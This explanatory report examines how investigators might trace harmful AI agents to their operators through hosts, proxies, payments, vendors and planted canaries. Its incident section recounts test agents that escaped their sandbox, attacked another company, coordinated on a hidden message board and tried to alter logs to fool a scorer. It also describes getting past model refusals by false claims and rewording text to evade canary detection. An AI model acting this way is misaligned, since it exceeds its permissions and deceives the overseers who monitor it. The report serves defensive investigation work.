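
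Agents that attack websites or servers depend on a different chain of companies. A cloud host needs other networks to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, a service called transit. Bulletproof hosts attract criminals by ignoring complaints and refusing to identify customers. But they still need transit, so the companies that sell it to them are in a similar position to the carriers that accepted SK Teleco's calls.

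The security company Recorded Future (2026) calls such businesses threat activity enablers and made them a new focus of its review of malicious infrastructure in 2025. In November 2025, its researchers reported that several of these businesses reached the internet through aurologic, a German company that sells transit and data-centre space. One was Aeza, a Russian host that the US Treasury had sanctioned that July.

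aurologic also serves ordinary businesses, and a transit company doesn't normally know what somebody is doing on one server inside a customer's network. It probably couldn't name the operator of a harmful agent. What it can do is threaten to disconnect the host, as the FCC can threaten RGTN. The host might then remove the agent or reveal who rented the server.

This threat is weaker on the internet than on the phone network. A US phone company removed from the Robocall Mitigation Database loses direct access to every other US phone company at once. The internet has no comparable register of hosts allowed to connect. If aurologic dropped a host, the host could look for transit elsewhere, perhaps in a country whose authorities took no interest.

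New hosts also replace those under pressure. Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* describes charges that US prosecutors unsealed in July 2026 against three Russians over activity that allegedly cost victims $62 million. The same week, the European Union sanctioned one of them and the hosting businesses Media Land and ML Cloud. Yet Intel 471 found several new bulletproof hosting services that had begun advertising since July 2025. Intel 471 doesn't report how much business they won, so the sanctions may have made such hosting scarcer or more expensive.

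Unlike someone tracing a phone call, an investigator tracing a web request can usually look up the host without asking each network on the route. The request normally arrives with the real network address of the last machine that sent it, because the website has to send its reply there. If the host refuses to help, though, the investigator may learn only its name.

### Traces that end at a household

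An operator can also use a residential proxy service, which sells access to household internet connections, so that the last machine is in a stranger's home. Some householders agree to share their connection for a small payment. Others have installed a free app without noticing that it relays strangers' traffic, or have a device infected with malware.

If an agent used such a service to post a defamatory article, this would happen:

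1. The agent sends its request to the proxy company.
2. The proxy company passes it to a device in somebody's home, which sends it to the website.
3. The website records the home's network address.
4. An investigator takes the address and time to the internet provider, which identifies the subscriber.

The internet provider answered promptly and truthfully, but the subscriber knows nothing about the article. This trace counts as complete in the hop calculation, yet it could still send the police to an innocent family's home.

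To get further, the investigator has to discover that the device was relaying traffic. A home router usually keeps no lasting record of the connections it handled, so someone may need to examine the device. The relay software may reveal which proxy company controls it, and that company may know which customer sent the request. But the company may be abroad, keep no logs or accept anonymous payment.

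A Web Bot Auth signature would reach the website intact over an encrypted web connection, because the proxy can't read or change the request it carries. An honest agent that used a proxy could therefore still identify its provider, but an operator who bought household addresses to look like a person would not sign.

Investigators have had more success against the services themselves. In May 2024, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of the alleged operator of 911 S5, a proxy service that had used free VPN programs to take over home computers. The network covered more than 19 million internet addresses. Prosecutors linked its customers to billions of dollars in fraudulent pandemic relief claims, which for years had appeared to come from ordinary homes.

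## Must a harmful agent use a company that keeps records?

Every proposal for tracing agents assumes that some company along the route keeps records. Even a phone company or host that refuses to help may have records that a court could later obtain. But an operator could try to avoid such companies by running the model at home, paying in cryptocurrency and attacking from hacked computers. How well this would work depends on the agent's purpose and which services it can replace.

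### What vendors know about misuse

The operators of the September 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how their own software split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to Claude. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences.

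Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that it did so with high confidence. But Anthropic named no individuals and did not explain what evidence led it to that group. It could see the group's use of Claude but not its use of any other models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It could identify some operators much more precisely than others:

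| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites, with articles in some 20 languages | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Which customers commissioned the articles |
| Software for a swarm of attack drones | A small freelance team in Russia | Whether Russian state bodies had funded the team, as it claimed |
| A specification for an anti-torpedo weapon | Somebody associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | Which person or company |

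Anthropic probably needed more than account details to identify these operators, since many used VPNs or false identities. In a hacking case, it identified two operators as undergraduates in China's Hunan province and knew that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. Details like these probably came from what the users typed. In another case, outside investigators tipped Anthropic off to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and confirmed the identities of the people involved.

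These cases show that some serious misuse runs on hosted models, but they don't show what share of it does, because a vendor can't see agents that run elsewhere and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, instead studied the prompt logs that tools such as Claude Code leave on a user's own machine. It also found criminals relying on hosted models, but its sample favours people who used such tools and were careless with those logs.

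A hosted model doesn't guarantee a useful record either. Anthropic found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found in May 2026, but the platform's operator regained access within days. Another operator used stolen access keys for a month, so the logs pointed to the keys' owners.

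### How far behind are open-weight models?

An operator can avoid the vendor by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best of these models are only months behind the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

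The lag appears to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months.

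Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) translates the lag into the length of task a model can handle. It uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, so the closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of:

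2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

So when the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. The length of task that open models can manage is also doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so the difference will shrink if both trends continue.

### When the gap matters

The gap hardly matters for the granddaughter call, because the agent only has to sound plausible for a few minutes and remember a bank account number. The same is true of harassment, fake reviews and propaganda. Anthropic describes a network of dating apps in which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people. The network also paid real people to chat with users, and a small model from another company suggested the workers' replies, so the operation didn't use a leading model for everything.

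The gap matters somewhat more for hacking, but less than you would expect from the figures. Apart from one campaign to copy a model's abilities, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved models weaker than its strongest, Fable and Mythos, and the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. If open models were also six to seven months behind in 2025, they had matched the hacking ability of the best models of September 2025 by about April 2026. An operator could then have attempted a similar espionage campaign without a vendor.

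A half-year lead over open models is most valuable when attackers and defenders are racing to find the same flaws. One group in Anthropic's report used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. A defender with a stronger model might find and fix such flaws before an attacker with an open model discovered them. The lead also matters for long intrusions into well-defended networks and for advanced biological research, where an operator may need the best model available. Even in these cases, the operator can wait for open models to catch up.

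Many malicious operators still use hosted models, even though open ones are now very good. According to Chocron and colleagues, they do so for the same reasons as everybody else. Refusals have also done little to drive criminals away from hosted models. Talos found that simply claiming to own the target was often enough to get a model to comply.

Some operators switch to another model when one refuses. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking actor who wanted to break into small apps inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, the actor moved to an uncensored one, which complied. In at least one case, the actor's agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

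If vendors regularly helped the police identify operators, criminals would have a much stronger reason to stop using hosted models. Their dependence on those models today is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under an effective tracing system, though careless operators would probably keep using them.

### Running an open model without a vendor

Someone who uses an open-weight model may still depend on a company. Many customers use these models through an inference provider, a company that runs the models on its own servers and charges for access. Fireworks, one such provider, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

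The operator's choice of where to run the model determines what records exist:

| Where the open model runs | Who has the customer's account | Who may have the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| At an inference provider | The provider | The provider, if it keeps logs |
| On AI chips rented from a cloud host | The cloud host | Only the operator, unless the host copies the machine |
| On the operator's own computer | Nobody | Only the operator |

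Owning the computer is the most private option, but the largest open models are too big to run on an ordinary computer. An operator must buy or rent several expensive chips, or accept a smaller, weaker model. A small model may be enough for a scam call, but a long intrusion is more likely to need a large one.

Even the first row can be misleading. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Customers who thought they were using Kimi had sent their conversations to an American vendor. An investigator who knew only that an operator used Kimi would have had no reason to ask Anthropic.

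A self-run agent may also have been built with a hosted model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. But the consultant's use of Claude left records of who built the platform and for whom. A vendor can therefore sometimes identify who built an agent, even if it can't see what the agent does later.

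### Paying without a bank

An operator who owns no suitable computer has to pay for one, and an agent may need to buy data or services as it works. The agent can pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and so avoid the bank records that card payments create.

The main protocol for this is x402, named after the web's rarely used error code 402, "Payment Required". Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how it works. Suppose an agent wants to buy a company's address from an online directory:

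1. The agent requests the address.
2. The directory's server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The agent's software signs an authorisation to transfer the price in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

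The ledger then shows the paying address, the receiving address, the amount and a one-time number that prevents anyone from reusing the authorisation. These entries don't expire, and because they are public, an investigator can read them without a court order. But the ledger doesn't show what the agent bought, and the entry looks the same as any other USDC transfer that uses this kind of authorisation. The directory and the facilitator may have more information, if they keep logs.

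### A registry with few working agents

A blockchain address alone does not identify a person, or even an agent. ERC-8004, a protocol that launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, could supply part of this information. Anyone can register an agent and receive a permanent number for it, in the form of a token that the owner can sell or give away. The token can point to a file that describes the agent's services, and the owner can declare a wallet for receiving payments. The protocol also has registries for customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work.

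Xiong and colleagues collected every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 170,000. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of the registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working service.

The feedback was no more reliable. On Base, 90.6% of reviewers showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts, and a false review typically cost less than a cent. Across the study, at least 93.8% of reviewers had no record of an x402 payment to anyone. A good rating therefore does not show that a real business is behind an agent.

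### The one clean link

Xiong and colleagues also tried to match x402 payments to registered agents, and found only one pattern that gives a reliable answer. The payment must go directly to a wallet that exactly one agent has declared at that moment. If own(*w*, *b*) is the set of agents that declare wallet *w* when the ledger reaches block *b*, the payment belongs to agent *a* only if:

own(*w*, *b*) = {*a*}

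The time matters because owners can change an agent's wallet. If three agents share the wallet, the ledger doesn't show which of them earned the money. A company might have several agents share a wallet for convenience.

Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done, breaks the link more thoroughly. On the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace for agents' services, a payment goes like this:

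1. The client opens a job, which receives a number, and names the agent that will do the work.
2. The client's x402 payment goes into an escrow contract that all jobs share. The transfer doesn't include the job number.
3. The marketplace marks the job as funded, without recording which transfer paid for it.
4. When the agent finishes, the contract sends the money, minus fees, to a payout address.

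The receiving address in the second step is therefore the same for every agent. The payout address in the fourth step doesn't help either, because none of the payout addresses in the study matched a wallet declared under ERC-8004. The payments that reviewers cited on Base also usually went through escrow, and 668 of the 669 reviews with an x402 reference led to the same escrow contract.

Even the clean link identifies only the agent that received the money. That helps if a harmful agent sells something, such as a fake investment service, although the registration still leads only to the owner's blockchain address. If a scam agent buys phone service with x402, its operator is on the paying side, and the link identifies only the seller, whom the investigator may already know.

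The investigator can follow the paying address back through earlier transfers. If the operator bought the USDC at an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the exchange may have the operator's name. An operator who received the coins from victims or other criminals may never have used such an exchange. x402 removes the bank from the payment, but the public ledger sometimes helps investigators recover part of the information a bank would have held.

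### What still needs a phone network or a server

Even an operator who runs the model at home needs a carrier to connect a call to an ordinary phone, like the one the man in the granddaughter call answered. With speech software on the same computer, the operator could do without both the voice platform and the vendor, but would still need an account with an internet calling company or a SIM card.

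An agent could call through a messaging app instead. The company that runs the app then has an account record, often with a phone number attached, and the victim has to use the same app. This would work better for a romance scam that has already moved to the app than for a surprise call to a grandfather.

An operator attacking over the internet has more ways to get a connection, but criminals often rent servers even when they could avoid it. One data thief in Anthropic's report used ten Amazon cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys. The dating-app network ran part of its system on Google Cloud, and a Russian espionage group used disposable rented servers to deliver malware.

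Criminals don't need to rent machines in such cases, because they can take over other people's. Talos describes an operator who mined cryptocurrency on computers running file-sharing programs with blank, default or weak passwords. The scheme had 582 machines connected at its peak. Such machines could also relay an agent's requests while the model ran at the criminal's home. The trace would then end at a machine's innocent owner, as with residential proxies.

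Publishing is also possible without an ordinary host. A French-speaking hacktivist described in Anthropic's report put a searchable database of people linked to a political movement on Tor, a network that hides where a site runs. An agent could defame somebody there too, though far fewer people would see it than on a popular platform.

### Where a record-keeper is hard to avoid

Whether an operator can avoid every record-keeper depends largely on whom the agent has to reach and how it gets paid. Some kinds of misuse need a particular company even if the model is self-run:

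| Misuse | Company that is hard to avoid | What avoiding it would cost the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise calls to ordinary phones | The carrier that connects the caller or issues the SIM card | Most potential victims |
| Fraud against people who pay by bank transfer | The bank with the receiving account | Victims who can't or won't pay in cryptocurrency |
| Posts, reviews or messages on a large platform | The platform | Most of the audience |
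| Attacks that need the strongest available model | The model vendor | A wait of roughly four to seven months |

The carrier and the bank are the most dependable sources of records, because their records don't depend on which model the operator chose. A platform will always have a record of the post, but that record may contain only a disposable email address and someone else's IP address. The model vendor is the least dependable source, because each new open model reduces the number of tasks that require a hosted one.

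Other kinds of misuse can leave no useful record with any company outside the operator's control. An operator with a suitable computer can run an open model, break into poorly protected servers through hacked machines, and demand a ransom in cryptocurrency. The victim's internet provider may log the traffic, but the log would lead only to the last hacked machine. Theft of secrets is even harder to trace because the thief may never ask for money.

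A government that uses agents against its own population is another such case. Mali's platform draws on the networks of the country's three mobile operators, which may well have records of what it collects. But the platform's designer removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a file on any phone number, and the intelligence service is unlikely to order a trace of its own activity for a victim.

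## Can separate records be joined to find one account?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

Both companies had detailed logs of what the agents did, but nobody knew that the two sets of logs recorded the same agents until a week after the intrusion ended.

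### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, after removing the agents from its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but said the model behind it was still unknown. The company couldn't tell whether a vendor hosted the model or the attacker ran an open-weight one, in which case there might have been no vendor to ask. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

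Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events as evidence, and AI tools helped its staff analyse them in hours instead of days. The staff first tried hosted models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, fuller timeline. Hugging Face had recovered logs that the agents left on another company's server and matched them with its own platform logs. Together, the logs covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Joining them showed what the agents had done but didn't identify who ran them.

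According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the contact a day earlier, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents on either date.

Just after noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators linked the activity to the hacking test and began stopping the test runs within six hours. They still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

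The match came on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators had found an account at a third company that the agents were using to store files. Some of those files contained Hugging Face credentials, the secret codes that give a person or program access to a service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. The companies then found more details in common:

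| Shared detail | In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | In files that the agents had stored | Among the credentials it had already replaced |
| An account at a third company | The agents' storage area | Connected with the intrusion |
| A hostname, the network name of a server | A server in OpenAI's own research systems | Connected with the intrusion |

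The credentials showed only that the companies might be investigating the same incident, because somebody else could have stolen them too. The account and the hostname made a coincidence very unlikely. The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source.

### What would have shortened the search

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders rebuilt the service, and testing resumed two days later.

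According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not realise that the agents had created a shared message board. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI refined that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly the monitoring would catch a different one.

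Simply comparing records might also have saved three days. When OpenAI first made contact, Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials, so it could have shared them without much risk. OpenAI might then have found them at once by searching its systems. Nothing in either company's account suggests that they compared such details that day, and neither had an obvious reason to, because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

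A standard procedure would remove the need for suspicion. Hugging Face could have sent the credentials, the hostname, the third-party account and the relevant times to every large model vendor as soon as it contained the attack. Chocron and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify the vendor from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. The storage account's provider might also have helped, since its access logs may have contained addresses on OpenAI's network.

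Most cases would be harder than this one. OpenAI ran both the model and the agents, so the companies didn't have to identify a customer. OpenAI also found its half of the evidence without a request. A vendor whose customer had launched the attack might have had only sessions that looked like legitimate security testing.

The number of agents could also complicate a trace. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. All of them belonged to OpenAI, but if they had belonged to many customers, finding one session would have explained only a small part of the attack.

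### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

The stolen credentials happened to connect the two investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such connections deliberately, by planting canaries in what an agent reads.

Suppose the police run a decoy phone line, and the agent behind the granddaughter call rings it. The trace would go like this:

1. An officer plays the grandfather and works the chosen canary into the conversation.
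2. The officer's words reach the model vendor as text.
3. The police note when the officer said the words. They send the canary and a narrow time window to every vendor that takes part, because they don't know which one the operator uses.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks any that match.
5. The vendor reviews the matches. It can warn or suspend a customer, preserve records, or identify the account to the police under the appropriate legal process.

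A short request starts the search, as in a phone traceback, but all the vendors can search at the same time. Because the vendors do the searching, the police don't see unrelated conversations. Nobody has to register an agent in advance, and the operator doesn't have to cooperate.

The protocol requires an honest vendor that keeps logs, links each session to an account and doesn't warn the operator about the search. It can't find an agent whose operator runs the model privately. Vendors should also authenticate each request, limit the number of requests an investigator can make, and record them for audit.

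One advantage of the vendor's log is that the agent normally can't access it. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own actions to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors use.

### Getting the canary to the agent

If the agent answers calls or messages, investigators can contact it and insert a canary directly. A scam agent that only makes outgoing calls is harder to reach, because investigators have to predict where it will go next and put the canary there. Chocron and colleagues call this estimating the agent's trajectory.

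An agent's next target is sometimes easy to predict. An agent that harasses the same person every day will probably email that person again, and one working through a company's staff directory may contact the next person on the list. At other times investigators know only what kind of target the agent tends to choose, and may have to prepare many decoys. If the agent never encounters the canary, the search finds nothing, but bad placement doesn't make an innocent customer more likely to match.

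Investigators can't plant a canary for an agent to read once it has stopped. They may still be able to use something it read earlier, because Chocron and colleagues also count as a canary any long string that was unique within the search window. If the man recorded his call, the police could ask vendors to search for one of his more unusual sentences. The voice platform's software may have transcribed a word incorrectly, so the vendor might need to allow for small differences.

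By this definition, Hugging Face's stolen credentials were already canaries. But searching only customers' sessions would have missed OpenAI's agents, which were running in an internal test. The agents also shared credentials on their message board, so the search might have returned many sessions that had only read the credentials there. A match shows only that a session contained the canary, so investigators still have to establish what the agent did with it.

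### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is a distinctive string of characters that the vendor can find by exact matching, or by matching after standardising details such as spacing. It might be a random reference number in an email or an unusual file name on a web page. If the string is long and random enough, it has practically no chance of appearing in an unrelated session.

Ordinary processing can destroy a lexical canary even when the operator isn't trying to hide. Speech software may transcribe a reference number incorrectly, and some agents summarise web pages or shorten old messages before sending them to the model. Chocron and colleagues found that a code's placement affects whether it gets through. In their conversation and hacking tests, the vendor recovered every code that reached the model. In their web page tests, each of the eight best placements got the code through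 more than 60% of the time, even when another AI model extracted the page's content first.

For a careless operator, a lexical canary is therefore cheap and accurate. A malicious operator can defeat it by rewording everything the agent reads.

A semantic canary is content that the vendor recognises by its meaning, style, behaviour, function or structure, even if the exact words vary. In a phone call, it might be the caller's mood or a habit of answering questions with questions. On a web page, it might be the site's purpose or the way it arranges information. The vendor has no fixed string to search for, so it uses a classifier, which is software trained to recognise such properties.

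A single semantic canary would match too many people. Plenty of callers sound anxious, so investigators choose several canaries and look for the combination. They start with a list of *n* possible properties, secretly pick *k* of them at random, and put all *k* into what the agent reads. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of those *k*:

|*P* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

*K* is the secret set, *P* is the set of properties the classifier finds in the session, and the bars mean the number of properties the two sets share. If *k* is 5 and *m* is 3, the vendor can miss two canaries and still find the session.

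The list of properties can be public because the operator doesn't know which ones the investigators chose, and a list of 30 contains 142,506 possible sets of five. The properties have to be ordinary enough not to stand out, and useful enough to the agent that removing them interferes with its task. Investigators test the candidates on normal material and discard any that are unusually rare or common.

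### Three tests

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings:

- **Conversation.** A small language model wrote 200,000 conversations about everyday requests, each with six turns per side. Another step rewrote some of the human's turns to include canaries from a list of 30 writing patterns.
- **Web pages.** The researchers added canaries to pages from a pool of 10,000 real English ones. They used about 200,000 unaltered pages to measure false matches.
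- **Hacking.** An agent attempted 15 purpose-built challenges in which it had to break into a small web application and recover a hidden code. The researchers rewrote the applications' pages to include canaries without changing the parts that the agent needed.

The table shows the results with five canaries per session. An uninformed operator rewords everything without knowing the list of possible canaries. An informed operator knows the list and tries to change any property on it.

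| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found, uninformed rewording | Found, informed rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |

The last column is the share of unmarked pages, sessions or conversations that matched anyway. The vendor can reduce this share by requiring more matches, but will then miss more of the marked ones. For web pages, requiring all five canaries reduced false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but also reduced recovery from 96.9% to 86.3%.

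Informed rewriting had little effect on web pages because a page repeats its purpose in its menus, headings and text, but a short conversation may contain each canary only once. This makes the granddaughter call harder to trace, because an informed operator could avoid a match about four times out of five at this setting.

### What evasion costs the operator

Rewriting can also remove information that the agent needs. In a separate conversation test with nine canaries, informed rewriting more than doubled message length and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. The vendor still found about 85% of the marked conversations. If the software in the granddaughter call garbled the grandfather's bank details or his daughter's name, the agent might give itself away.

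But Chocron and colleagues measured how much information these conversations lost, and didn't test whether a scam would fail. The granddaughter agent has to understand roughly what the man says and repeat an account number that the operator gave it, so it could probably still succeed if some details were lost.

The evidence from hacking is more direct. With six canaries on the page, informed rewriting reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. With seven, it fell from 31% to 9%. With five, the agent did slightly better after the rewriting, probably because the sample was so small. Adding canaries also changed the success rate without any rewriting, so exactly how much evasion lowers it is uncertain.

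An operator could instead have the agent abandon any conversation that might contain canaries. Since the canaries are ordinary properties, the agent would also abandon many normal conversations. In one test, an agent that followed this approach strictly would have abandoned 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions.

Those losses would ruin many businesses, but a scam agent's calls cost very little. An operator who can call ten thousand people in an evening might accept losing most of them, particularly if the alternative is arrest. Losses from evasion are a stronger deterrent when the agent has one particular target, such as a well-defended company whose pages it has to read.

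### How far the results can be trusted

One small model wrote all the conversations in the test. A vendor's live logs also contain legal documents, code, long arguments and conversations in many languages. Some canaries may turn up in that material much more or much less often than they did in the test.

The recovery figures for the hacking sample with five canaries come from only 28 marked sessions. The vendor still recovered 20 of them after informed rewriting, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 85% for the recovery rate. The researchers measured false matches on 150 sessions, so one more false match would have raised the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. They also chose one of the classifier's settings after seeing how the alternatives performed, which may have made the results look better than they would on new data.

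In the web and hacking results, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, and a longer text gives a classifier more chances to find a property. Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length, so the extra text may explain part of both the high recovery rates and the low rates of false matches.

The results show that semantic canaries can remain detectable after ordinary rewording, but are too imprecise to predict how often a real trace would succeed. Even a low rate of false matches can be a serious problem when a vendor searches many sessions.

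### Two hundred wrong answers

Suppose 100,000 sessions are active at a vendor during the search window, and only one belongs to the scam agent. With the conversation setting in the table, 1.5% of the others, or about 1,500 sessions, would match by chance, so the vendor needs a stricter rule.

Chocron and colleagues also report results for conversations with nine canaries, of which at least six must match. That reduces false matches to 0.20% and recovery to 79.0%. The expected number of false candidates is then:

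100,000 × 0.002 = 200

So the vendor's list would contain about 200 wrong sessions and, 79% of the time, the right one. A session picked at random from the list would have about a 0.4% chance of belonging to the scam agent. The right session might rank near the top because it should match more canaries than most others, but a match alone would not justify suspending an account or arresting anyone.

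Because of the base-rate problem, even a test that is wrong once in 500 times would produce mostly false matches when searching 100,000 sessions for one. It would produce about 200 false candidates, and searching five vendors of that size would produce about 1,000.

The police could repeat the test with a new secret set of canaries and keep only the candidates that match both times. If the two rounds are independent, the expected number of false candidates falls to:

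100,000 × 0.002² = 0.4

The chance of finding the right session both times is:

0.79² ≈ 0.62

Two rounds therefore turn an unmanageable list into one that will often contain a single candidate, but they miss the agent 38% of the time. Using three rounds and accepting any candidate that matches at least twice would work better:

| Rule | Expected false candidates | Chance of finding the right one |
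|---|---|---|
| One round | 200 | 79% |
| Match in both of two rounds | 0.4 | 62% |
| Match in all of three rounds | 0.0008 | 49% |
| Match in at least two of three rounds | 1.2 | 89% |

These figures assume that nobody is trying to evade tracing. In tests with nine canaries, recovery after informed rewriting was 92% when two canaries had to match, but only 47% when four did. Requiring six matches would probably lower recovery further, so several rounds might fail against an informed operator.

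The rounds may not be independent either. Someone who writes long, varied messages to a chatbot may match more than one set by chance, which would leave more false candidates than the table shows. An operator's software may also remove the same kinds of canary in every round. And the police need to reach the agent again for each round, which could take days if they are waiting for it to call another decoy.

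### Narrowing the search with other records

Other companies' records can rule out false candidates without another round. The phone carrier records when the granddaughter call began and ended. If only 1% of the active sessions at the vendor fit those times, the expected number of false candidates in a single round falls from 200 to about two.

A recording of the call would help even more, because it shows the time of every turn. Each time the officer stops speaking, the agent has to send the model a request within a second or two, so the vendor should have a record of a request at each of those moments. Few other sessions would have the same pattern. The operator could disguise it by adding delays, but a ten-second pause before every answer would make the supposed granddaughter sound suspicious.

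Nobody appears to have tested canaries together with call timings. The combination could be especially useful against an informed operator, because the vendor could require fewer canaries to match and use the timings to rule out the extra false candidates. It would work less well if the agent reads a web page and acts on it an hour later.

Large accounts create a different difficulty. Suppose a voice platform has 5,000 conversations running at once under a single vendor account. At a false-match rate of 0.2%, about ten of those conversations will match by chance in every round:

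5,000 × 0.002 = 10

The platform's account would then appear on nearly every list, whether or not the scam agent uses the platform. A match in two or three rounds would be strong evidence against a customer who runs one session at a time, but almost no evidence against the platform. The vendor could use repeated matches only by comparing the platform's customers separately, which would require the platform to attach a different code to each customer's requests.

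## Does the account lead to the person responsible?

Suppose the voice platform does separate its customers, and the search for the granddaughter agent ends at a small debt-collection firm whose owner says she knows nothing about the call. She may be lying, or somebody may have stolen her access key or opened the account in her firm's name. Or she may have told an agent to recover overdue bills, and the agent made up the granddaughter story because it worked. The account record could look the same in every case.

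### When the account holder is also a victim

Phone companies made hacking claims in about 7% of completed traces in 2024, or at most about 350 cases. The Industry Traceback Group reports that such claims are increasing, but does not report how many were true. The real share of traces involving hacking could be higher than 7%, because some customers never notice a break-in.

Thieves also steal and trade credentials for cloud and model accounts, as in the Anthropic case where an operator used stolen access keys for a month. The size of this trade is unclear. Even a good count of stolen keys on sale wouldn't show how often a trace leads to a theft victim, since some keys no longer work and some buyers only want free computing.

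Account records can help test a claim of theft. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which proposes stricter customer checks, lists two warning signs as reasons to check a customer's identity again: an American company whose calls come from a foreign network address, and a dormant account that suddenly places a large number of calls. Both would also fit a stolen account. In the granddaughter case, the police can also look at the bank account that was to receive the $3,000. If it belongs to the debt-collection firm, the owner's story about a thief becomes much harder to believe.

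A false identity can go unnoticed for a long time even in a government register. Walker, the former fraud investigator, found that the listed contact for a phone company called Chase Tech was a victim of identity theft. The FCC removed Chase Tech from the Robocall Mitigation Database ten months after he reported this, according to Commsrisk. The company's filing should have contained a plan for preventing robocalls but instead contained a medical journal article about hysterectomies, which would have given anyone who opened it reason to doubt the name as well.

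### What a phone company has to know about its customer

US phone companies already have a know-your-customer duty. They must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, which includes knowing who those customers are. The FCC has never prescribed particular steps, so a company can choose its own as long as they actually restrict illegal calling.

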